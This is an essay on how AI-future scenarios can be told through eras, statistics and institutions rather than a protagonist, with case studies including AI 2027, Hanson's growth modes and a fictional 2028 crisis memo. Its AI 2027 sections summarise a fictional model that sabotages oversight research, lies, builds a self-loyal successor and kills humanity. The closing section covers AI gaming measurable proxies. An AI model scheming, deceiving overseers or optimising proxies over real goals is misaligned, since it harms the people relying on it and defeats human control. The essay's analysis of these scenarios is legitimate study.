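# AI futures told through markets, institutions and statistics instead of a central actor

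## What is an AI future without a central actor or a climax?

A scenario describes a possible course of future events to help people think about the future, not necessarily to predict it. Military planners, companies and governments have long used scenarios, and researchers now write them about advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do today. The most widely read of these AI scenarios has a leading company, a close rival and a decision that determines the outcome. Others have none of these, and describe changes that nobody in the scenario chose, such as wages falling relative to profits over twenty years or ministries coming to depend on software that none of their staff can check.

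According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced planning scenarios in the 1950s. Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, each much like the synopsis of a play or film, and used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* (1967, reprinted in Toffler's *The Futurists*, 1972), Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener wrote that a long scenario gives the analyst a feeling for events and for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices". They valued scenarios for showing what individual political personalities can change, but a scenario could also follow a nation, a culture, a class or the world as a whole.

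Later definitions emphasise either driving forces or story. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in a 2014 glossary reproduced by the Openmod Initiative, a network of energy modellers, bases a scenario on assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed definitions in the scenario-planning literature and concluded that a scenario is a plausible story about the future that belongs to a set of alternatives. The two definitions are compatible, since a story can be about prices and technologies, provided the writer finds something other than a character to connect one date to the next.

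An agent-centred plot is a story in which identifiable people, organisations or AI systems make the choices that decide the outcome. A climax is a single event or decision that decides the outcome. In a climax-free future, the outcome builds up over time instead. A dramatic event, such as a bank failure or a war, can still happen as long as the world would have ended up in much the same place without it.

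A multipolar world has many AI systems, firms or states of comparable power, none of them dominant. Such a world can still have a climax, for example if six equal states all depend on one treaty. A future with a single monopoly can lack one if the monopoly absorbs an economy over forty years without any decisive day. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats concentration as a matter of degree. Its two axes are the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In its scenario "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds progress back while small, cheap models spread to local machines and local languages. The summary opens with no leading company, and the closest thing to a protagonist is Europe, which gains ground as American investment stalls.

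### A story with a leader and a vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example of the opposite kind. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. The scenario appeared in April 2025, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

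The leading company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional company used to avoid singling out a real one. Other developers are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain focuses on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that are good at AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are writing code, and OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without those copies. By September, the company's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and is quietly sabotaging the research that would expose it.

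"AI 2027" is organized month by month only from January 2027. Before that, each heading covers about a third of a year ("Mid 2025", "Late 2025"). "AI 2027" explains that its forecast up to 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that events become much harder to predict once AI accelerates AI research. So the monthly headings begin at about the point where the trends are no longer enough and the story depends more on people's decisions.

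The decision comes in October 2027. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee has to choose between shelving Agent-4 and carrying on. The evidence against the system is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is two months behind. *AI 2027* adds in its website summary that the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

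In both endings of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten splits 6–4 over whether to keep using Agent-4, and two members changing sides make the difference. In the race ending, the majority votes to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. That successor wins the government's trust, and once there are enough robots to run the economy, the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to "slow down and reassess". Outside researchers join the project, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shut it down. Its replacements lead to a superintelligence that answers to the committee, and prosperity follows, with a very small group of people in control of the AIs.

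The vote is arguably less of a climax than it looks. Many choices remain after it in the slowdown ending, including a presidential decision in February 2028 to try to beat China instead of making a deal. In the race ending, the takeover itself is slow. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it prefers to gather influence by giving good advice and trading favours, and a reader who started at that chapter might take the story for one of gradual loss. Still, AI 2027 gives a date for the turning point in the race ending, describing that December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of control. The chapter headings also reflect where human choices are thought to still count, since they become yearly after that month in the race ending but stay monthly until November 2028 in the slowdown ending.

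The team's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the same structure but a happier course of events. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team seriously recommends such a deal. Much of the change is now gradual, but it still depends on an agreement between two identifiable parties.

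### Four devices in place of a protagonist

Writers who don't use a protagonist need another way to connect the years. One way is periodisation, which means dividing time into named eras or phases, so that the reader follows the change from one state of the world to the next. The author can start a new era in a year when nobody made an important decision.

An author can also tell the story through statistics, giving figures such as the unemployment rate or the electricity data centres use at successive dates. A trend dashboard is a set of such measures, updated regularly to show where a process stands and where it is heading.

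A share is the fraction of a total, such as output or income, that belongs to one group. If an economy doubles in size while workers' share of national income drops from 60 to 40 per cent, workers earn a third more than before, but their income has fallen relative to that of the owners of capital.

The remaining device is grammatical, at least on the surface. Writers make institutions and markets the subjects of their sentences, as in "the ministry delays", "the industry consolidates" and "the market punishes". "Gradual Disempowerment" relies on such subjects to describe how people could lose influence in many small steps, with no AI seizing power.

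### One change told twice

Suppose that a maker of garden tools hands its purchasing to AI agents and that its rivals follow. Here is the change as a plot:

Janet Pryce, who runs purchasing at Dunmore Tools, lets AI agents order the company's steel because her director wants costs down by the summer. Her deputy points out that the agents have dropped two old suppliers without asking anyone, and she overrules him. By autumn Dunmore is undercutting its rivals, and they buy agents of their own. When steel runs short three years later, Pryce tries to take the ordering back and finds that nobody left on her staff knows the suppliers.

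And here it is as a change in a sector:

AI agents place 4 per cent of the garden-tool industry's orders for materials in the first year and 85 per cent in the third. Firms with agents pay about 8 per cent less for steel, and firms without them lose customers until they adopt agents or close. The industry cuts its purchasing staff by two thirds. The number of suppliers falls from 140 to 45 because the agents favour sellers whose own systems reply immediately. When steel runs short in the fourth year, firms that try to buy it without agents lack the staff and contacts they need.

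The plot gives the reader these things, which are missing from the sector version:

- a motive (the director's target) and a warning that somebody ignored
- a moment at which one person could have acted differently
- somebody to hold responsible, and some sense of what it is like to lose a skill one's job depends on

The sector version gives the reader these, which are missing from the plot:

- how far the practice spread, and how fast
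- the size of the cost advantage, and what became of firms that held out
- the loss of suppliers across the whole industry, which Pryce could not have seen from her desk

Readers of either version may also draw a conclusion it doesn't support. A reader of the plot may decide that a better manager would have prevented the trouble. The sector figures make that doubtful, because if Pryce had refused, Dunmore would probably have lost customers to the next firm that adopted agents, and the industry would have reached the same point a little later. A reader of the sector version may decide that nobody could have prevented it, but the figures don't establish that either. The firms might have agreed to keep a minimum number of trained buyers, or a regulator might have required it, but nobody in the example tried. Andrew Critch's Production Web stories, in which companies automate until no person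 directs them, raise the same difficulty for a whole economy.

Few real texts are as tidy as these two. *AI 2027* has a panel of "key metrics" for 2026, with a trillion dollars of global capital spending on AI and 2.5 per cent of American power capacity devoted to it. It also tracks shares of the world's AI computing power, with OpenBrain at 20 per cent and China at 10 by August 2027. It mostly refers to its fictional human characters by office (the President, the CEO, the General Secretary) and gives names to companies and AI systems. Accounts built on statistics are just as mixed. Most include an anecdote about somebody's job, a named firm or a crash, as does the memo about an economic crisis in 2028 that Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published in February 2026. A 2025 paper by Townend and co-authors compared data-based, narrative and technological ways of anticipating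 the future, and found that narrative has a fundamental role as a framing device.

Classification therefore depends on which parts of the text determine the outcome. A rough test is to remove a named person or organisation and check whether the ending still follows. Removing the Oversight Committee from *AI 2027* also removes the point at which its endings divide. In the garden-tool industry, the agents still end up placing most of the orders, no matter which single firm is removed.

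### Causes and dangers

Evidence can help settle whether accounts of the second kind work as well on readers as stories about actors. It has to show separately whether readers learn what causes what and whether they learn how great the danger is. A reader could follow every step of the garden-tool example and not be worried, because it is only about garden tools. Another could finish *AI 2027* badly frightened but unable to explain why Agent-4 turned out misaligned.

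Vice President Vance's reading of *AI 2027* shows how the answers can diverge. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes an interview in which Vance, asked about a pause in AI development, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Gyges takes this as a sign that the scenario failed, and argues that only readers already invested in AI safety would think safety was the most important part of the story. One politician is thin evidence for that, especially since Vance's office gave him his own reasons to worry about China. But *AI 2027* does list the race with China among its main lessons, as a pressure that leads developers to cut corners on safety. Vance seems to have understood the race and taken it as a reason to continue development.

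A story can also be clear on either question and still be wrong. *AI 2027* puts the first superhuman coder in March 2027. In July 2025 its authors added a note that changes to their forecast had made their median (the date they thought as likely to be too early as too late) a year and a half later. In November they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who took "2027" from the original had understood it, but held the date more firmly than they did. Statistics can mislead in the same way, since the 85 per cent in the garden-tool example is also easy to remember and nobody measured it.

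## How do eras and phases take the place of a plot?

A history told in eras needs a variable that defines each era, a boundary between one era and the next, and a reason for the change. In the garden-tool industry, the variable could be the share of orders that AI agents place, with the second era beginning when that share passes one half. The change happens because firms without agents pay more for steel and lose customers.

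Without the variable, the phases are only labels. If a writer calls the second phase "the age of automation" without saying whether it concerns orders, jobs or profits, nobody can check a real industry against it. If the boundary is missing, the reader knows the direction of change but not how far it has gone, or whether there is still time to train some buyers. Leaving out the reason is probably the worst omission, because the reader then learns that people order steel and later agents do, but not what might have prevented the second phase.

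### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson told two million years of economic history without any individual characters. He tracked world product, the market value of everything the world produces. Because nobody recorded it for most of that time, Hanson started with the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates, which were based on population figures, and replaced the oldest ones with newer research. That gave him 54 data points.

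A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same length of time. Hanson calls a long stretch of such growth a growth mode, and he first modelled world product as several exponentials added together:

W(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term has a size c at the starting date and a doubling time D. Hanson chose the values that brought the sum closest to the data on a logarithmic scale, where a 10 per cent error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. With four terms, the average error was 1.8 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

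In this model, an era begins when its term becomes the largest in the sum. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every hundred years, and a new one of a single unit doubles every ten. After fifty years the new economy is only about 2 per cent of the total. It overtakes the old one in year 111, but no inventor or founding law that year causes this, because the new economy has been growing at the same rate since year 1.

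Hanson looked for something that had grown this way inside the farming economy and suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He thought the match was only weak evidence.

Adding the terms assumes that the old and new economies don't affect each other. Hanson preferred combining two terms x and y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting a for the change from hunting to farming was 2.4, which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return.

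| Mode | Doubling time (plain sum) | Largest from | Doubling time (CES) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions fit the data about equally well, but they put the start of the industrial era 117 years apart. The CES version gives the later date, 2020, because it makes the industrial transition so slow that the older kind of growth still accounted for most of the economy in 2000. Hal Finney read an earlier draft that gave the date as 2019 and mistook it for a typing error, as he told Hanson in a mailing-list exchange in March 2000.

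Hanson says less about why one mode gives way to another. His simplest explanation is that a faster mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. That may be true, but it doesn't explain which features of a large farming economy made factories possible.

### Guessing the next era from the last few

Hanson also asked whether another mode might follow industry. He assumed that the next jump in speed would resemble one of the earlier jumps. The CES version has three, each of which cut the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Applying those factors to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

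The three answers are close together, but they rest on less evidence than it seems. One of the jumps is from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, to the growth of the human population. Hanson acknowledged that brain size isn't world product, so only two economic transitions remain. The plain sum uses four jumps, and its answers range from about 18 days to four years.

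The date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry multiplied world product by as much as hunting or farming did before the next mode replaced it, the CES version would put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the industrial term moves the date to 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested both versions on data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold because it put the industrial transition around 2060. He concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

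Even the number of past eras depends on the data. Another message in the same mailing-list thread quotes a check from the March draft. That check used a different series of De Long's and found two modes before farming, the second starting in 691,000 BC. The May text has only one mode before farming. The writer of the message was alarmed to learn that De Long's main series included a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four to account for better products since 1800.

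There may also be no separate modes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that growth has been by far the fastest since the Industrial Revolution, but says that continuous acceleration could have produced this as well as a new mode could. The eras would then be labels for parts of a smooth curve. David Roodman, who modeled the same history in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but he thinks nobody can be sure whether the recent one will.

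In May 2000, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely within a century. In the December version, he wrote that the same pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the pattern rests on only two transitions.

### Eras at different speeds

Hanson tracks a single variable, so he gets a single sequence of eras. The historian Fernand Braudel showed that the same years can belong to several histories moving at different speeds. He belonged to the Annales school, a group of French historians who turned from kings and battles to economies, landscapes and habits. His best-known book, published in 1949, is about the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II of Spain.

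Samuel Kinser's 1981 article on the book, summarised in *Braudel, History, and Patterns*, calls Braudel's three kinds of time geographical, social and individual. Geographical time covers people's relations with mountains, coasts and climate, and hardly seems to move. Social time covers economies, states and civilisations, which rise and decline over generations or centuries. Individual time covers battles, treaties and royal decisions, which Braudel compared to foam on the tide. The New York Review of Books described how the book gave less attention to diplomatic and political narrative and more to social and economic history, and how groups came to matter more than individuals.

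Braudel gave the slow end of the scale its usual name, the *longue durée* or long duration, in the essay *Histoire et sciences sociales* (1958). He called the middle speed "conjunctures". The historian Carl Weiner points out that the word is plural and refers to cycles that recur and affect one another. Rising and falling prices are an example.

These histories run side by side, so a boundary in one need not be a boundary in another. A king's death ends a reign but may not change the price of grain. Similarly, an AI laboratory can release a new model every few months, while companies take years to reorganise around it and electricity grids take longer still. A scenario that puts all three under one heading, "2028", can give the impression that they changed together. Lee (2018), in *Lessons of the Longue Durée*, reads the 1958 essay as treating time as a social construct. That reading fits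 the practical point that a writer has to choose which history to divide into eras.

Philippe Carrard, a literary scholar who studied the prose of the Annales historians, described how they narrated by stages. They describe a society at one time and then at a later time, and the reader finds the story in the differences. Villages have emptied, for example, or land has passed into fewer hands, though no chapter follows a family as it leaves its farm. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur nevertheless thought that Braudel's book had a plot. Narrating by stages suits slow change, but a writer can easily describe both stages well and skip how one led to the other.

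### *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by the blogger L Rudolf L, divides a future with advanced AI into three periods, 2025–2027, 2027–2030 and 2030–2040, and ends with a short section on the years beyond 2040. The periods differ mainly in what has become cheap. In the first it is software, and by 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars. In the second it is most intellectual work done at a desk, and in the third it is physical labour.

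Each change creates pressure for the next. Once anyone can copy a software product in days, prices collapse, and a stock-market correction follows in late 2026. Founders and investors then look for businesses that are harder to copy, which leads them to robots. Robots need data from real workplaces, so they arrive slowly at first. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029. The industry ships 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, and by 2040 robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people.

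Competition drives the third period. Firms keep human supervisors because the law requires them, while rivals in other countries operate without them. The United States and China each fear losing the race to build robots. By the end, robots mine the metal for more robots, and their legal owners no longer understand what they own.

Individuals do appear, mostly in the first two parts. Sam Altman of OpenAI announces "AGI achieved" (artificial general intelligence) in 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shares a Nobel Prize with a physicist and an AI system. Late in 2027 Anthropic's leaders tell President Trump and senior officials that they have reached AGI, but the officials don't see why this model matters more than the others, and the meeting has no consequences. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, alarm at the White House leads to the committee and its vote.

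By the 2030s, real people no longer appear in the story, and L Rudolf L notes in the comments that the companies are gone too by the middle of the decade. The remaining decision-makers are identified only by office. A US president changes the regime in Venezuela at the press of a button, and the Chinese leadership commits to the perpetual existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. These decisions matter enormously to the people affected, but the number of robots keeps growing whatever is decided.

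At least one reader commented that AI progress seems to "mysteriously decelerate" in 2030, where the last period begins. L Rudolf L disagreed, replying that AI systems keep improving, but research has to wait for expensive experiments and a lack of intelligence no longer holds back much of the economy. The commenter still expected robots to multiply far faster. The two disagree about real bottlenecks, but the change in what is being tracked probably added to the confusion. The earlier periods follow what AI systems can do and the last one counts robots, so a reader still looking for smarter systems may well conclude that progress has stopped.

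### Inevitability and disguised climaxes

Critics of periodisation can object that naming an era makes everything before it look like a step towards it, as in "hunting, farming, industry". Hanson partly accepted this, since on his interpretation most other changes either hardly matter or were "largely predetermined" by the underlying forces of growth. Braudel faced a similar complaint. *Temps long*, a French essay on his idea of duration, lists four main criticisms of it, the first being that it treats human action more as an effect of history than as a cause. In a scenario about AI this could do harm, because readers who think the outcome is settled have little reason to try to change it.

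An account can show that people had few options without implying that they had none. Weiner finds Braudel's treatment of the state inadequate but still credits the book's slower parts with evidence of how limited Philip II's choices were. A scenario writer can also say what would have prevented the next era, or let different places go different ways. L Rudolf L does some of this by having India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks, and the European Union automate later than the United States. Neither choice slows the spread of robots elsewhere, so the reader learns that people could live differently in 2040 but sees little sign that the world as a whole could have gone differently.

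A second objection is that a sharp boundary between eras is just a climax with the characters removed, but a climax has to decide something. Hanson's farming transition, the sharpest in his model, marks the date when one quantity overtook another. Populations that lived by farming had been growing for several thousand years by then, and no decision taken in 4856 BC would have reversed the result.

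The distinction is harder to keep when change is fast. Hanson worked through a case in which a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous level. By 2047 the economy is growing by a larger factor than it had in the two million years up to 2040. People living through those six years would have good reason to see them as decisive, and they would be right if a choice made then, such as who owns the new economy, fixed everything afterwards.

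*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* has a turning point of this kind, but it falls within a period, so a critic who looked only at the dates between periods would miss it. By 2027, researchers in the scenario know how to train a model to accept changes to its goals, a property called corrigibility. L Rudolf L gives this only a few sentences. One commenter called it "somewhat plausible and big if true", and another thought the passage simply declared the problem solved. If the technique had failed, the AI systems of the 2030s might have pursued their own goals. The ending, in which people can direct their AIs but still lose control of events, would then no longer follow.

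## How do statistics and dashboards carry a story?

An era can last for decades, so a writer who uses eras still has to show what changes within each one. Published statistics can show this because governments and companies release them on known dates, and each release gives the reader a new figure to compare with the last.

A figure's level shows how things stand, its rate of change shows which way they are going and how fast, and its composition shows which groups account for it. A figure can also surprise people if forecasters expected something else. The US jobs report for November 2026 had all four elements. Employers cut 6,000 jobs after adding 144,000 in October, while economists had forecast a gain of 90,000 (The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November*, 2026). The surprise was 96,000 jobs, sixteen times the size of the fall. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000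 jobs, and healthcare gained 17,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

A figure is surprising only if someone expected a different one, so a surprise brings people's beliefs into an account that may not name anyone. Those beliefs can rest on figures that are later revised. The report that showed an unexpected loss of 6,000 jobs in November also cut September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, according to *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026), an RTTNews story. A scene set on the day of the first release shows what people believed at the time, which may be quite different from what was happening.

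### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) tells most of its story through such releases. Citrini Research wrote the story as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, based on an idea from its co-author, Alap Shah. The preface describes it as a scenario and not a prediction.

The memo opens with the morning's unemployment figure, 10.2 per cent, which is 0.3 points worse than expected. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 2 per cent on the news and is now 38 per cent below its high of October 2026. Traders have "grown numb", although six months earlier such a figure would have triggered an automatic halt in trading. In a few lines the reader learns how bad things are, how long they have been getting worse and how used to it people have become. The reader learns the cause later, when the memo goes back to 2026.

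In that year, companies start laying off office workers and spending the savings on AI. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue, cut more staff and replace them with AI too. Citrini Research calls this a "negative feedback loop" because it is harmful, though engineers would call it positive feedback because each change produces more of the same change. Economists dispute whether such a loop would continue unchecked, and the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that software jobs were rising (Fortune, 2026).

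Nine invented headlines mark the stages of the crisis. Each one carries the name of a real news outlet, company or agency. Most of them also take the story to a new part of the economy, as these seven do:

| Date in the memo | Figure in the headline | Where the story goes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | ServiceNow's shares fall 18% | Software companies and their customers |
| October 2026 | Job openings fall below 5.5 million | The labour market |
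| April 2027 | Growth in Mastercard purchases slows from 5.9% to 3.4% | Card fees and the banks that depend on them |
| April 2027 | Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software debt | Private lenders |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000 | Spending by well-paid households |
| September 2027 | Lenders value Zendesk's debt at 58 cents on the dollar | Life insurers that hold such loans |
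| June 2028 | House prices are down 11% in San Francisco | Mortgages |

Headlines are short and have dates, and they let the reader move from card payments to life insurance without following a character. They also make invented numbers look measured. Several give the cause with the figure, which real statistics seldom do. In one, Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan "as" automated customer service erodes its revenue. A real company would report the revenue, and analysts would argue about the reason.

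The memo's best-known phrase is "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of what a country produces. In the memo, GDP keeps growing well into the layoffs while real wage growth collapses. A cluster of AI chips in North Dakota now produces what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to, but the chips don't spend money on goods and services as the workers did.

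Taken literally, the phrase is misleading. Every dollar of output in the national accounts is also a dollar of somebody's income, so the money from the North Dakota cluster does reach its owners. The memo describes a loss of spending by people who lost their jobs, but total demand would fall only if the owners left most of their gains unspent and uninvested. Still, the phrase works well as a name for the gap between healthy total output and struggling households, and a reader can remember it without knowing any national accounting.

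In the memo, the official data eventually show the downturn. They miss it at first because well-paid people who lose their jobs live on savings for two or three quarters. By the second quarter of 2027, GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row, and the unemployment claims in the next quarter remove any remaining doubt.

### The people and the crash

A few people appear in the memo, mostly to explain what the figures don't show. One is a procurement manager who buys software for a large company. A salesperson expects to raise the price by 5 per cent, as in the previous year. The manager mentions that he has been talking to OpenAI about replacing the product altogether, and they renew the contract at a 30 per cent discount. A chart of falling software prices would not have shown that the customer got the discount just by threatening to leave.

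Another character is a friend of the narrator's, a senior product manager at Salesforce earning $180,000 a year. She loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Citrini Research then writes that "the point is less the individual story and more the second-order math," and asks the reader to multiply her case by a few hundred thousand workers, who also push down the wages of existing drivers.

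If 300,000 people each lose $135,000 a year, their combined income falls by about $40 billion, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the $20 trillion or so that American consumers spend. That alone would not cause a depression. The memo's scenario requires either far more layoffs or much of the damage to come from the lower wages and bad loans. A reader who remembers only the product manager could easily miss this.

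The memo also describes a crash in November 2027. Life insurers have put their customers' savings into loans to software companies, and the loans are going bad. Regulators in New York and Iowa make the insurers hold more capital against those loans, so they have to raise money or sell assets when nobody wants to buy. Shares in Apollo, which owns one of the insurers, drop 22 per cent in two days, and the Federal Reserve holds an emergency meeting.

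The recession began months before the crash, which resembles a climax but, according to the memo, "only served to accelerate" what was already happening. Without the crash, unemployment would still be rising in 2028, though share prices might have fallen less. The memo's language is sometimes more dramatic than the events. For example, it calls Mastercard's results in April 2027 "the point of no return" but doesn't explain what anybody could have done before then.

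### What happened to share prices

The memo came out on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 per cent, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Many of the companies in the memo fell much further. The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6 per cent, and that Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo lost at least 4 per cent.

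Commentators disagreed about how much the memo contributed to the selling. TheStreet Pro called it the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, wrote that the memo may have played a role, but he rejected its economics. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners who were already on edge.

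Investors had other reasons to sell. President Trump had said on the Saturday that he would raise his new tariffs from 10 to 15 per cent, and CBA Newsroom put that first in its account of the day. Fear of AI also predated the memo. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) described Monday's fall as the latest in a series that started when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released a set of office tools on 30 January. The S&P 500 had lost 1.6 per cent on 12 February amid similar fears (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*), a bigger drop than the one after the memo.

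IBM had the day's most striking fall, losing 13 per cent in its worst day since 2000. The memo never mentions IBM and probably did not cause the fall. Digital Today noted that Anthropic had announced the same day that its coding tool could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

Economists usually study such questions with an event study, which compares a share's movement over a few days with the movement they would expect given the overall market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) outlines one for news about AI agents. It gives no separate result for 23 February, because the days around that date overlap with those around another event on the 24th. Even a separate result would not isolate the memo's effect, because Citrini Research chose companies that AI agents seemed likely to hurt, and other news about agents would have hurt them too. A better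 test would compare the memo's companies with similar ones it leaves out.

The memo probably caused part of the extra fall in the companies it names, which lost at least four times as much as the index within a day of publication. The case that it caused the whole market to fall is weak.

### The memo's October and the real one

In the memo, the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October 2026 and the Nasdaq index passes 30,000. The real S&P 500 had reached 7,844.52 by 28 October, according to *Börse New York* (2026). The Nasdaq fell short, with a record close of about 27,600 on 6 October, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). The memo also has job openings falling below 5.5 million that month, down 15 per cent in a year. There were actually 7.7 million, 569,000 more than a year earlier, as EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) reported,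 and the recent low was 6.9 million in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). The latest US unemployment rate, for November, is 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year before. The memo's forecast of 10.2 per cent unemployment is for mid-2028, so it can't be checked yet. So far, the memo has been close on share prices and badly wrong on jobs, which matter more to its argument because layoffs set off everything else in it.

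The memo is about right on the size of a fall in ServiceNow's shares but wrong on most of the explanation, so the matching number proves little. In the memo, shares in the company, which sells software for running offices, fall 18 per cent after its third-quarter results because customers have laid off staff and cancelled their licences. After the real third-quarter results, the shares fell 18 per cent in evening trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026). *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet*, by Schneider, Köhler and colleagues (2026), puts the loss at the close of trading at 27 per cent. But revenue had grown by 20.5 per cent, and Asianet Newsable attributed the disappointing profit largely to the purchase of another company, although its headline also mentions concerns about AI.

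### What an aggregate hides

An aggregate is a total or average over many cases, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, and a large change in a small group may barely affect it.

November's unemployment rate, for example, fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent, but hardly any of the improvement came from more people working. The rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the labour force, which is those people plus everyone with a job. According to the RTTNews story, the number of people with jobs rose by 22,000 while the labour force shrank by 178,000, so the number of unemployed must have fallen by 200,000. That is about 0.1 per cent of a labour force of around 170 million, enough to account for the fall in the rate.

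Rainey noted that economists call this a fall for the wrong reason, but also quoted Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the same report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one. The Straits Times linked the smaller workforce to retirements and the crackdown on immigration. A scenario writer could open either a story about a boom or one about people giving up with "unemployment falls to 4.0 per cent".

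A national layoff total can obscure a rise in a small sector. In October, total US layoffs were at their lowest in more than two years. But in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, the layoff rate rose to 2.7 per cent, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). The sector's layoffs rose by 25,000, while employers across the country laid off 1.6 million people. A crisis like the one in the memo could therefore begin among office workers without showing in the national total, though the sector figure doesn't prove that one has begun or that AI is responsible.

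### When the figures look good

In these cases a more detailed breakdown of the figures would help. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, describes a future in which such breakdowns would eventually stop helping, because powerful AI systems are working to improve the figures rather than what they measure.

Part I of Christiano's essay distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help worked. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. Machine learning helps far more with the easily measured goals, because it can search an enormous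 number of strategies for the ones that score best.

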